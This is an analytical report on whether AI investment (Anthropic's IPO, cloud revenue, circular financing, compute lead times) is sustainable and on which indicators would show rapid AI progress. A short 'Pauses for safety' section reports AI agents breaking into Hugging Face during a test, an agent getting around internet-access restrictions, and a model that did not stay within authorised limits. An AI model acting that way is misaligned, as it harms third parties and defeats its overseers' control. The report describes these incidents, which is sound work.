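An auditor has to check the annual accounts in an American prospectus, but figures for part of a year usually get a lighter review. The third-quarter loss is the nine-month loss minus the first-half loss, using the nine-month figure of $1.3 billion from TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. The 2024 computing cost comes from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which describes the 2025 figure as a threefold increase.

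Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions "an additional $5 billion", which is probably an increase rather than the quarter's total. Khaleej Times also reports that Anthropic earned less revenue per dollar of computing than before, and if it had spent only $5 billion, it would have earned much more per dollar.

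Many headlines instead reported Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. About $72 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The charge used no cash and doesn't show whether selling AI is profitable.

Anthropic's growth has slowed but remains very fast. Its revenue rose about 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third, a pace that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Its run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, more than twice its revenue of $35 billion in the 12 months to September, because a run rate projects recent sales over a full year. Some of those sales may not last. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025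 and that many large clients have no long-term contract.

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had reported annualised revenue of $50 billion to investors and expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had already put annualised revenue near $70 billion in September. The reports may use different definitions or dates, but with a $20 billion gap between them, any growth rate based on them would be unreliable.

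Cloud providers publish quarterly revenue figures that combine AI with other services. Amazon reports that third-quarter sales at AWS, its cloud division, rose 39% from a year earlier to $46 billion. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable, but that figure includes sales of the AI chips Google designs. A chip sale brings in all its revenue at once, while a rental spreads it over years, so the two growth rates are not directly comparable.

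### Sales that pass from one company to the next

Total revenue is as easy to overcount as total investment, because the same money passes through developers, cloud providers and chip makers. Based on the third-quarter figures, Anthropic spends about $59 on computing for every $100 it receives from customers. Much of the $59 goes to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which spend part of it on chips. If $30 reaches a chip maker, the three companies in the chain report combined sales of $189, although customers outside the industry paid $100.

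The owners of the equipment receive only the part of developers' revenue that is spent on computing. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate of $131–151 billion is more than a third of the $385 billion in the repayment calculation, but it therefore overstates how much the owners receive. If all the equipment served developers with Anthropic's costs, their customers would have to pay about $650 billion a year for the owners to receive $385 billion. This matches JPMorgan's estimate only by coincidence, since the bank was considering several years of investment.

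Cloud revenue can also come from a developer's investors rather than its customers. In 2025, Anthropic's computing cost $2.7 billion more than its total revenue, so it paid for at least that much of its computing with money it had raised. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 1.8 times its computing costs, which makes the cloud providers' sales to Anthropic much better evidence of final demand than they were a year earlier.

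Future orders are more doubtful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with AWS and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". A September draft of the prospectus put Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure obligations at $518 billion, and Observer reports that an updated version put them at nearly $900 billion. Cloud providers can plan data centres around these orders, but Anthropic can pay only if its own customers keep buying.

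### Cash, debt and new shares

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. It turned negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but the widely reported figures cover different periods. Amazon's outflow of $42.4 billion is for the 12 months to September 2026, while Alphabet's $9.1 billion and Meta's $2.1 billion are for the third quarter alone.

Amazon's free cash flow nevertheless worsened quickly. Its 12-month outflow had been only $7.6 billion one quarter earlier, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Each 12-month figure adds the latest quarter and drops the same quarter a year earlier, so free cash flow in the third quarter was $34.8 billion lower than in the third quarter of 2025.

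A company can make a profit while its free cash flow is negative, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its life, while free cash flow includes the whole payment at once. Amazon made a profit of $20.7 billion in the quarter. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* points out that Amazon also had an outflow of $23.5 billion in the 12 months to June 2022. But a company can't keep increasing its investment faster than its operating cash grows without raising money from outside.

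Technology companies have begun raising outside money on a large scale. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt in the third quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, and analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the third quarter of 2027. Meta plans to sell up to $95 billion of shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that SpaceX has agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers.

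Investors became less willing to fund AI development during the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after it reported results, the largest one-day fall in its history. OpenAI reportedly cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion and lowered its target valuation. Borrowing also became more expensive for risky companies. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Has Delivered 'Zero Payoff' Outside Big Tech*, the yield on the lowest-rated American corporate bonds rose from 15.9% to 18.1% in a month, though these bonds come from many industries.

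Anthropic's share sale in November showed that a fast-growing developer could still raise very large sums. Anthropic (2026) sold about 1.13 billion shares at $83, including a small number from existing shareholders, for $93.5 billion in total. It raised another $26 billion privately. The share price was above the range Anthropic had first proposed. However, it valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, while investors had valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October.

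### Circular financing

The private sale involved Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. Several of these companies sell computing or chips to Anthropic, so some of their investment may return to them as sales. The International Monetary Fund calls such arrangements circular financing.

An October 2026 stability report examined 14 deals announced since 2023. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* reports that the deals involved about $300 billion of equity investment, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future purchases. These amounts measure different things, so adding them together would not give a meaningful total.

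Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all renting the provider's computers. The provider reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid anything. If the developer uses the computers to earn $15 billion from customers, the provider has financed a successful buyer, as equipment makers often do. If the developer earns only $2 billion, the reported sales have made demand look much stronger than it was.

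The arrangement also concentrates losses. A provider may own shares in a developer, guarantee its debts and depend on its future orders. If the developer fails, the shares lose their value, lenders call on the guarantees and the orders disappear, all at once. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". It considers most of the investing companies financially sound, but many of the commitments depend on a few weaker recipients.

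The IMF became more worried over the year. In October 2025, its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that companies were financing the boom mainly with equity, according to Realtid's *IMF*. In April 2026, the IMF still said that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October 2026, large cloud companies accounted for 10% of new investment-grade bonds worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024. The IMF then modelled a scenario, separate from its main forecast, in which a reversal of AI investment would lower global GDP by up to 0.4% by 2028.

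Anthropic only partly fits this description. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent less than $10 billion more than it had earned. On balance, investors' money therefore paid for at most about half of the $19 billion it had spent on computing since the start of 2023. The risk comes mainly from the much larger sums it has promised to spend.

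### Limits that money removes slowly

Companies with enough money can still have trouble getting working computers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait for them at different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
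| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On this estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. Longer waits also make investors more cautious, because they have to finance the next expansion before they can see whether the last one has paid off. Epoch calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030 if its growth continued, but that longer waits would delay this to about 2035. It acknowledged that the delays could be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects usually take one to two years.

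Adding money to one part of the supply chain may only move the shortage to another. A finished data centre can't operate without power, and an AI chip needs fast memory as well as a processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*, the leading chip, memory and storage makers have sold most of their production years in advance. When supply can't grow quickly, extra spending mostly raises prices.

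The slowdown Epoch predicted is not yet visible in spending. Epoch's later estimates show Anthropic's spending on computing growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Leading developers can outgrow the market for a while by taking a larger share of it, but they cannot all do so at once.

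### Pauses for safety

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some work deliberately. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July test, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

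OpenAI paused a second time in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company halted training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

The known pauses were short compared with the time it takes to build a data centre. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Even short pauses could distort a comparison between progress and investment over a few months, because companies keep paying for chips while training is paused. If test scores stayed flat during a pause, that would not be evidence that extra computing had stopped helping.

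A longer pause seems unlikely without an agreement between companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development, but thezvi reports that the company's prospectus does not commit it to slowing down alone. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. Its new shareholders invested expecting growth, which would make a long pause harder for its management.

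### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate what slower growth in computing would do to METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers use more compute for experiments. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, the long-run result is:

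growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

In the research equation, the exponent λ describes how strongly ideas respond to research input, and β describes how quickly they get harder to find. The response e is how much the horizon rises with training compute when algorithms stay the same. From two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the researchers estimate that e is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The 2022 scaling law, combined with a constant chance of error at each step, implies that the horizon would grow by only 40%. The difference suggests that the average loss doesn't capture much of what larger models gain on long tasks.

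The cited estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula gives a fourfold yearly increase in the time horizon. If compute growth slows to about 2.2-fold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon only doubles each year. If spending stops growing and each dollar buys a quarter more capacity every year, as in recent American data, the horizon eventually grows by only about 20% a year.

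Based on OpenAI's forecast that its spending will slow after about 2028, the researchers expect models to reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

The dates already look too late, because the forecasts started from a doubling time of seven months. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17 hours in spring 2026. At METR's more recent doubling time of 129 days, horizons would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) roughly 14 months later. Under the model, immediately halving the growth rate of compute would double that to about 28 months. The proportional effect could be right even though the original dates are wrong.

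The model assumes that compute limits research, so faster work by AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result, since halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI that did most of the research could change the result considerably.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) allows for this. Its model covers AI progress from when AI automates coding to when it surpasses the best human experts in every scientific field. It assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and that the most capable AI does research ten times as fast as the first automated coder with the same compute. If compute doubles every six months, this takes about 18 months. By the same formula, it would take about 32 months with constant research compute, and progress would still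 accelerate. The crucial values are assumptions, so the result only shows what could happen if AI becomes a very good researcher.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also finds that limits on compute might matter less. It estimates how many known techniques researchers could still have developed under a given cap on compute, and concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, a technique that takes little compute to develop may give its main benefit only in large models, as the switch to transformers did. Developers might also need to run many failed experiments to find a technique that works.

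The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* is much more pessimistic. It argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, it argues, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050. The forecast depends on revenue, which has grown quickly at the leading developers since the essay was published.

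### Whether demand justifies the spending

Customers are buying more even as suppliers struggle to keep up, which is the best argument that the investment can keep growing. Anthropic had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year in September, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. Amazon's AI cloud business and its chip business each had a run rate above $25 billion by July, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

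The cloud divisions are also profitable after depreciation. In the third quarter, AWS kept about 39% of its revenue as operating profit. Google Cloud kept 36%, up from 24% a year earlier. These margins somewhat overstate the return on the investment, because companies don't start depreciating equipment until a data centre opens, and much of what they bought in 2026 is not yet in use. The margins also depend on the assumption that servers last about six years. If servers became worthless after three, their yearly depreciation would roughly double.

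People who see a bubble doubt that customers will keep paying. IBTimes UK reports that Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist who found no AI gains in other companies' profits, argues that many executives increasingly see AI use as a cost that squeezes their margins. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, thinks very little of what businesses do requires the most advanced models. If he is right, customers could switch to cheaper models, and developers would have less money for the next training run even as more people used AI. The IMF warns that AI might need less investment than companies expect. More efficient chips and models would benefit users but could leave the owners of today's data centres with equipment they can't rent out profitably.

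The Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank, objects more to the financing than to the technology. It argues that lenders are repackaging speculative data centre debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments, and compares this with the repackaging of risky mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Selling the debt this way would make a fall in demand more harmful, but it isn't evidence that demand will fall.

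Share prices can't settle the argument, because they depend heavily on guesses about the distant future. Benartzi and Puntoni, who study decision-making and marketing, give an example. If a company will produce $100 of value in five years and investors want a 10% return, it is worth $62 today. If it will produce $50 in ten years and investors want 20% for the higher risk, it is worth $8. Both sets of assumptions could be reasonable for the same AI company.

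Revenue so far fits fast growth in real demand better than a boom with few paying customers, but it doesn't yet show that demand is large enough to cover the investment. The two leading developers would have to earn several times what they do now to pay for the equipment the industry is buying, and each further year of investment raises the amount they need.

### When investors lose but the technology advances

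A technology can succeed after many of its investors have lost money. In Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, investors funded far more lines than they could profit from, and railway shares fell by about two thirds between 1845 and 1850. But the network grew from about 2,400 miles to more than 6,000 in the same five years, and passengers and manufacturers benefited for decades.

American telecommunications companies made a similar mistake with fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did, and most of the new fibre lay unused in the early 2000s. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest companies involved, went bankrupt in 2002. Their cables kept working, and the cheap capacity later helped make video streaming and cloud computing affordable.

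A company can fail even when its idea is right. Benartzi and Puntoni mention Pets.com, an online pet shop that closed in 2000, less than a year after its shares began trading, though most pet food is now sold online. Amazon survived, but its shares fell 94% between 1999 and 2001 and took nearly ten years to recover. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence about whether the models were useful.

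A crash in AI investment could slow AI's progress more than earlier crashes slowed railways or the internet. Fibre can carry traffic for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. AI servers last only about six years. If new investment stopped, cheap chips from failed companies might help researchers for a few years, but then most of the equipment would need replacing. The buildings and power connections would remain, and later developers could install better chips there once someone was willing to pay for them.

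## Which results would count as evidence of rapid progress

A result supports one view over another only to the extent that it is more likely if the first view is true than if the second is. A crash in AI shares, for example, could happen whether or not the models were still improving.

### How much a result should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change:

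new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if progress is rapid / chance of the result if it is stalling)

Suppose someone thinks rapid progress and a stall are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A result with a probability of 0.8 under rapid progress and 0.2 under a stall raises the odds to 4 to 1, which is an 80% probability of rapid progress. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the odds rise only to 1.125 to 1, or 53%. The second result fits rapid progress better than the first, but it is very weak evidence because a stall would probably have produced it too.

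A new record on an old benchmark is usually weak evidence of rapid progress. Developers know the test and release several models a year, so one of them will probably beat the old record even if progress is slow. If the chance of a new record is 90% when progress is rapid and 80% when it is slow, ten independent records would raise the probability of rapid progress from 50% to 76%. But a few models set most of the records, often with the same training, so ten actual records would raise it much less.

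Success on an unseen test is much stronger evidence. Suppose the best model has a 50% chance of matching people on a new kind of test within a year if progress is rapid, and a 10% chance if progress is stalling. Success would raise the probability of rapid progress from 50% to 83%. Failure would lower it only to 36%, because even fast-improving models would often fail. The closest real case is ARC-AGI-3, on which the best score with a standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months.

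One good year for national productivity is only weak evidence of rapid progress. Suppose such a year has a 50% chance of occurring under rapid progress and a 45% chance under a stall. If we start out thinking the two are equally likely, a good year raises the probability of rapid progress from 50% to 53%, and a bad year lowers it to 48%. Even the absence of an economic boom may be uninformative. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are very optimistic about AI's capabilities, yet they consider GDP growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, growth will almost certainly stay below 10% over that period however fast the models improve.

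Some indicators are ambiguous. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* argues that the total pay of software engineers should have risen noticeably if AI had made them much more productive, and that it hasn't. But whether total pay rises depends on demand. If each engineer produces twice as much and the price of software halves, total spending on software rises only if customers buy more than twice as much. If they buy 50% more, spending falls by a quarter. Total pay could therefore stay flat even if AI had made engineers much more productive.

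### Ten indicators

In the table below, "rapid" means roughly keeping up the pace since 2024, and "stall" means falling clearly below it. Some thresholds come from published trends, forecasts or policies named in the table. Those marked "proposed" are judgements, and others might reasonably choose different values. The time-horizon dates are median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of predictions).

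| Indicator | Rapid progress | Stall | Time needed | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year or more (Epoch AI's recent trend) | 8 points a year or fewer (the rate before April 2024) | 6–12 months | Depends on the choice of benchmarks |
| 80% time horizon | 8 hours before 2028 (superforecasters' median) | Not 8 hours by the end of 2030 (experts' median) | 1–4 years | Too few long tasks; cheating |
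| New kinds of test | Best model matches people within a year (proposed) | Below a quarter of the human score after two years (proposed) | 1–2 years | Training on similar problems |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | Falls threefold a year from better algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | Falls no faster than the price of computing (proposed) | 1 year | Leaves out the cost of checking |
| OpenAI agents' success on its staff's 4–8 hour tasks | 80% by the end of 2027 (proposed) | Below 50% by then (proposed) | 1 year | The mix of tasks changes |
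| Speed of AI progress | Twice the earlier pace because of AI (Anthropic's policy), at two or more developers (proposed) | Back to 1.2 times (an estimate by Todd for spring 2026) | 1–2 years | Hiring or catching up can look the same |
| Training compute for a fixed capability | Falls tenfold a year (proposed) | Falls less than 2.8-fold a year (Ho and colleagues' rate up to 2023) | 1 year | Matching an old result is easier than setting a new one |
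| Releases by developers who use every kind of AI tool | Double, and total use of new software rises (proposed) | Still only 30% higher (Demirer and colleagues' result) | 1–2 years | Releases differ in size |
| US labour productivity | Over 3% a year for five years, fastest in industries that use AI most (proposed) | 1.5% a year (the 2007–2019 average) | 5–10 years | Revisions and other causes |
| Leading developers' combined revenue from outside customers | More than doubles each year (proposed) | Grows less than 30% a year (proposed) | 3–12 months | Price rises; short-lived contracts |

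The time horizon may already have passed eight hours. It was about 3.1 hours in spring 2026 and would reach eight in less than six months if it doubled every 129 days, but METR's older tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long. OpenAI's agents would slightly exceed the 80% threshold if their recent pace continued. Their success rate on these tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, and the same pace along an S-shaped curve would bring it to about 87% by the end of 2027.

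Training compute for a fixed capability has its own row because it strongly affects whether AI research can accelerate by itself. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models two kinds of improvement. Better capability lets AI do more kinds of research task, while better efficiency lets the same chips do more of the tasks AI can already do. Self-sustaining acceleration needs both, and it occurred in 49% of the paper's simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether it would occur.

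The revenue threshold is below recent growth because large companies rarely keep growing so fast. Todd calculates that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Anthropic's revenue from customers rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, although *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* claims that AI companies' revenue from customers has plateaued.

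More frequent releases can make capability appear to rise faster than it does. Suppose a developer's ability rises by one point a month. If it releases a model every six months, its public score is on average three points behind its real ability. Switching to monthly releases shrinks that gap to half a point, which gives the public score a one-time gain of 2.5 points even though research is no faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* prepares its data in four ways, one of which removes this effect by drawing a line between successive records. Its main conclusions hold in all four.

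### Reading results against investment

Testers should compare time horizons, scores on new tests and agents' success rates at constant cost, because a developer can often improve these results by paying for more inference. They could cap spending at a fixed share of what it would cost to pay a person for the same task. The ECI should be compared with the computing used for training and experiments, revenue with the cost of serving customers, and labour productivity with the capital that firms use.

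The amount of AI work done at a constant cost can grow. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same computing capacity could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

Capability rising while total compute stays flat would be the best evidence that better methods can sustain progress. This result might have a 50% chance of appearing if better methods can sustain progress, and a 5% chance if progress depends almost entirely on more compute. In that case, seeing it would raise the probability that better methods can sustain progress from 50% to 91%. The total would have to include compute for experiments as well as final training runs, and stay flat long enough for developers to use up improvements they had already found.

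Capability is now rising along with compute, which makes the cause much harder to identify. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find faster progress but a higher research cost per unit of progress. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), critics of METR's report on Anthropic similarly objected that the company's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but developers also spend money on experiments and staff.

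As with capability points per dollar, a rising cost per unit is not by itself evidence of a stall. The pace of progress over the next year would be more informative. If Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time jump, for instance from moving compute into reinforcement learning, its progress should slow towards the old rate. If AI assistance is compounding, progress should speed up again even if spending doesn't grow faster.

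If spending rose while capability stayed flat, that would be evidence of a stall only after a year or two, because new data centres take time to open. Researchers would also have to check that the money had bought more computing for development. Todd reports that the price of renting computing power, which had usually fallen about 30% a year, rose 30% in the four months before his article. He treats this as a possible sign of acceleration, since customers will pay more for chips that run useful agents, but shortages of memory or electricity would also raise the price.

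If capability grows more slowly after spending levels off, that is evidence of dependence on investment rather than of a technical limit.

### How expert panels have done

The Forecasting Research Institute's panels have repeatedly underestimated how well models would score on benchmarks. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that participants in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test). Superforecasters underestimated them more than experts in the field did.

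In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

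A reader of that article explains why the jump was less dramatic than it looks. The four leading models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Because the test had only 15 problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's score runs from about 12% to 62%. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but the result doesn't show that models made five years of progress in a few weeks.

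In the survey of April and May 2026, respondents forecast how long the 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was about 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so one model had already achieved most of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year. The estimate has a wide confidence interval, but the median forecasts still look too low.

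Forecasters have also expected too much. Participants in a separate survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The benchmark's faults could explain part of the gap, because if about 16% of its tasks reject correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. But the same forecasters predicted only about half the revenue that leading AI companies earned.

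Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much after overestimating benchmark scores. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone who thinks benchmarks miss most of what matters can expect scores to rise fast and human-level AI to arrive late. A surprising score should change that person's forecast for human-level AI very little.

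The panel's forecasts use a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters' median was 2047.

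### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In early 2026, the nonprofit compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It rated the pace of progress on each prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast, and put the overall pace at about 0.65.

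That average gives equal weight to each category, such as revenue or compute. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a higher figure, 0.75, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The project preferred the lower figure because it was less uncertain about how much compute would grow than about what a given amount of compute would achieve.

The table adds the scenario's figures for 2026, most of which the project listed as things to watch, and the latest comparable values.

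| Measure | Result for 2025 | Scenario for 2026 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% by mid-year; scenario 85% | none | |
| 80% time horizon | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace | about 3 working weeks | 3.1 hours in spring |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | about $20 billion; scenario $18 billion | $55 billion | $81 billion (Anthropic, October) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in October; scenario June | $2.5 trillion | about $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, November) |
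| AI's effect on research speed | behind schedule | software research 1.9 times as fast | overall progress 1.7 times as fast (estimate for Anthropic) |

The time horizon has two grades because the chart published with the scenario contained an error. Progress matched a corrected version but was much slower than the original line. It is now far behind the figure for the end of 2026, which is three working weeks. Even the nine hours that Naam extrapolates from the ECI for OpenAI's models is less than a tenth of that. He also calculates that the original scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks agents can do by a factor of more than 100.

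The grade for research speed is low partly because of how the project calculated it. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a member of the project explained that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. This put reality further behind the scenario at the start, even if AI's help then grew quickly.

METR's November report greatly changed the project's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. They base this figure on METR's estimate that the pace had risen 1.9-fold and its guess that AI caused 80% of the increase. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

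A result that unlikely is strong evidence against the model that produced the forecast, unless the measurement is wrong. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. With the same 80% share, AI's effect would be 1.32 instead of 1.7, which is close to the forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, according to thezvi. Whether the result was a shock or only slightly above his forecast therefore depends on which METR analysis is used. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic thought the published report left out too much, and that Cotra, who finds it alarming, also wants far more concrete evidence.

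Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. This second forecast will be fairly easy to test. Suppose the chance is 50% on their view and 2% on a typical panel expert's view. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should give Lifland and colleagues' view a 34% chance of being right if no AI can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, and a 96% chance if one can. If developers had deliberately slowed down, the lack of such a system would be much weaker evidence against the forecast.

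### Dates that move

A forecaster's date for human-level AI can move without any new measurement of progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Measured time horizons had grown faster than he expected, but he had also reduced the horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

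The project looked for other indicators partly because time horizons are only weakly linked to automation. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to track how much AI speeds up software engineers. They extrapolated the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of one means AI gives no help. A rise from 1.5 to 2, for example, counts as a doubling, from 0.5 to 1. This measure is closer to the work that matters, but the data it relies on, such as staff estimates, have been poor.

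The same caution applies to Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. If its date for general AI moves later, its users have become less optimistic, but nobody can grade the forecast until the date passes. Narrower questions also take years to resolve. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, and only 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

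### Forecasts of imminent breakthroughs and plateaus

Very optimistic forecasts for 2025 failed. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of 2025, but none did.

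Forecasts of a plateau have also done badly, at least for benchmark scores. Todd notes that the faster trend in the ECI began in early 2024, when people were saying that pre-training had hit a wall. The debate continued after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, when the best ECI score was near 150. The best score reached 167 in September 2026. A plateau in the reliability of unsupervised work is harder to rule out. A rough calculation from OpenAI's records suggests that the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October.

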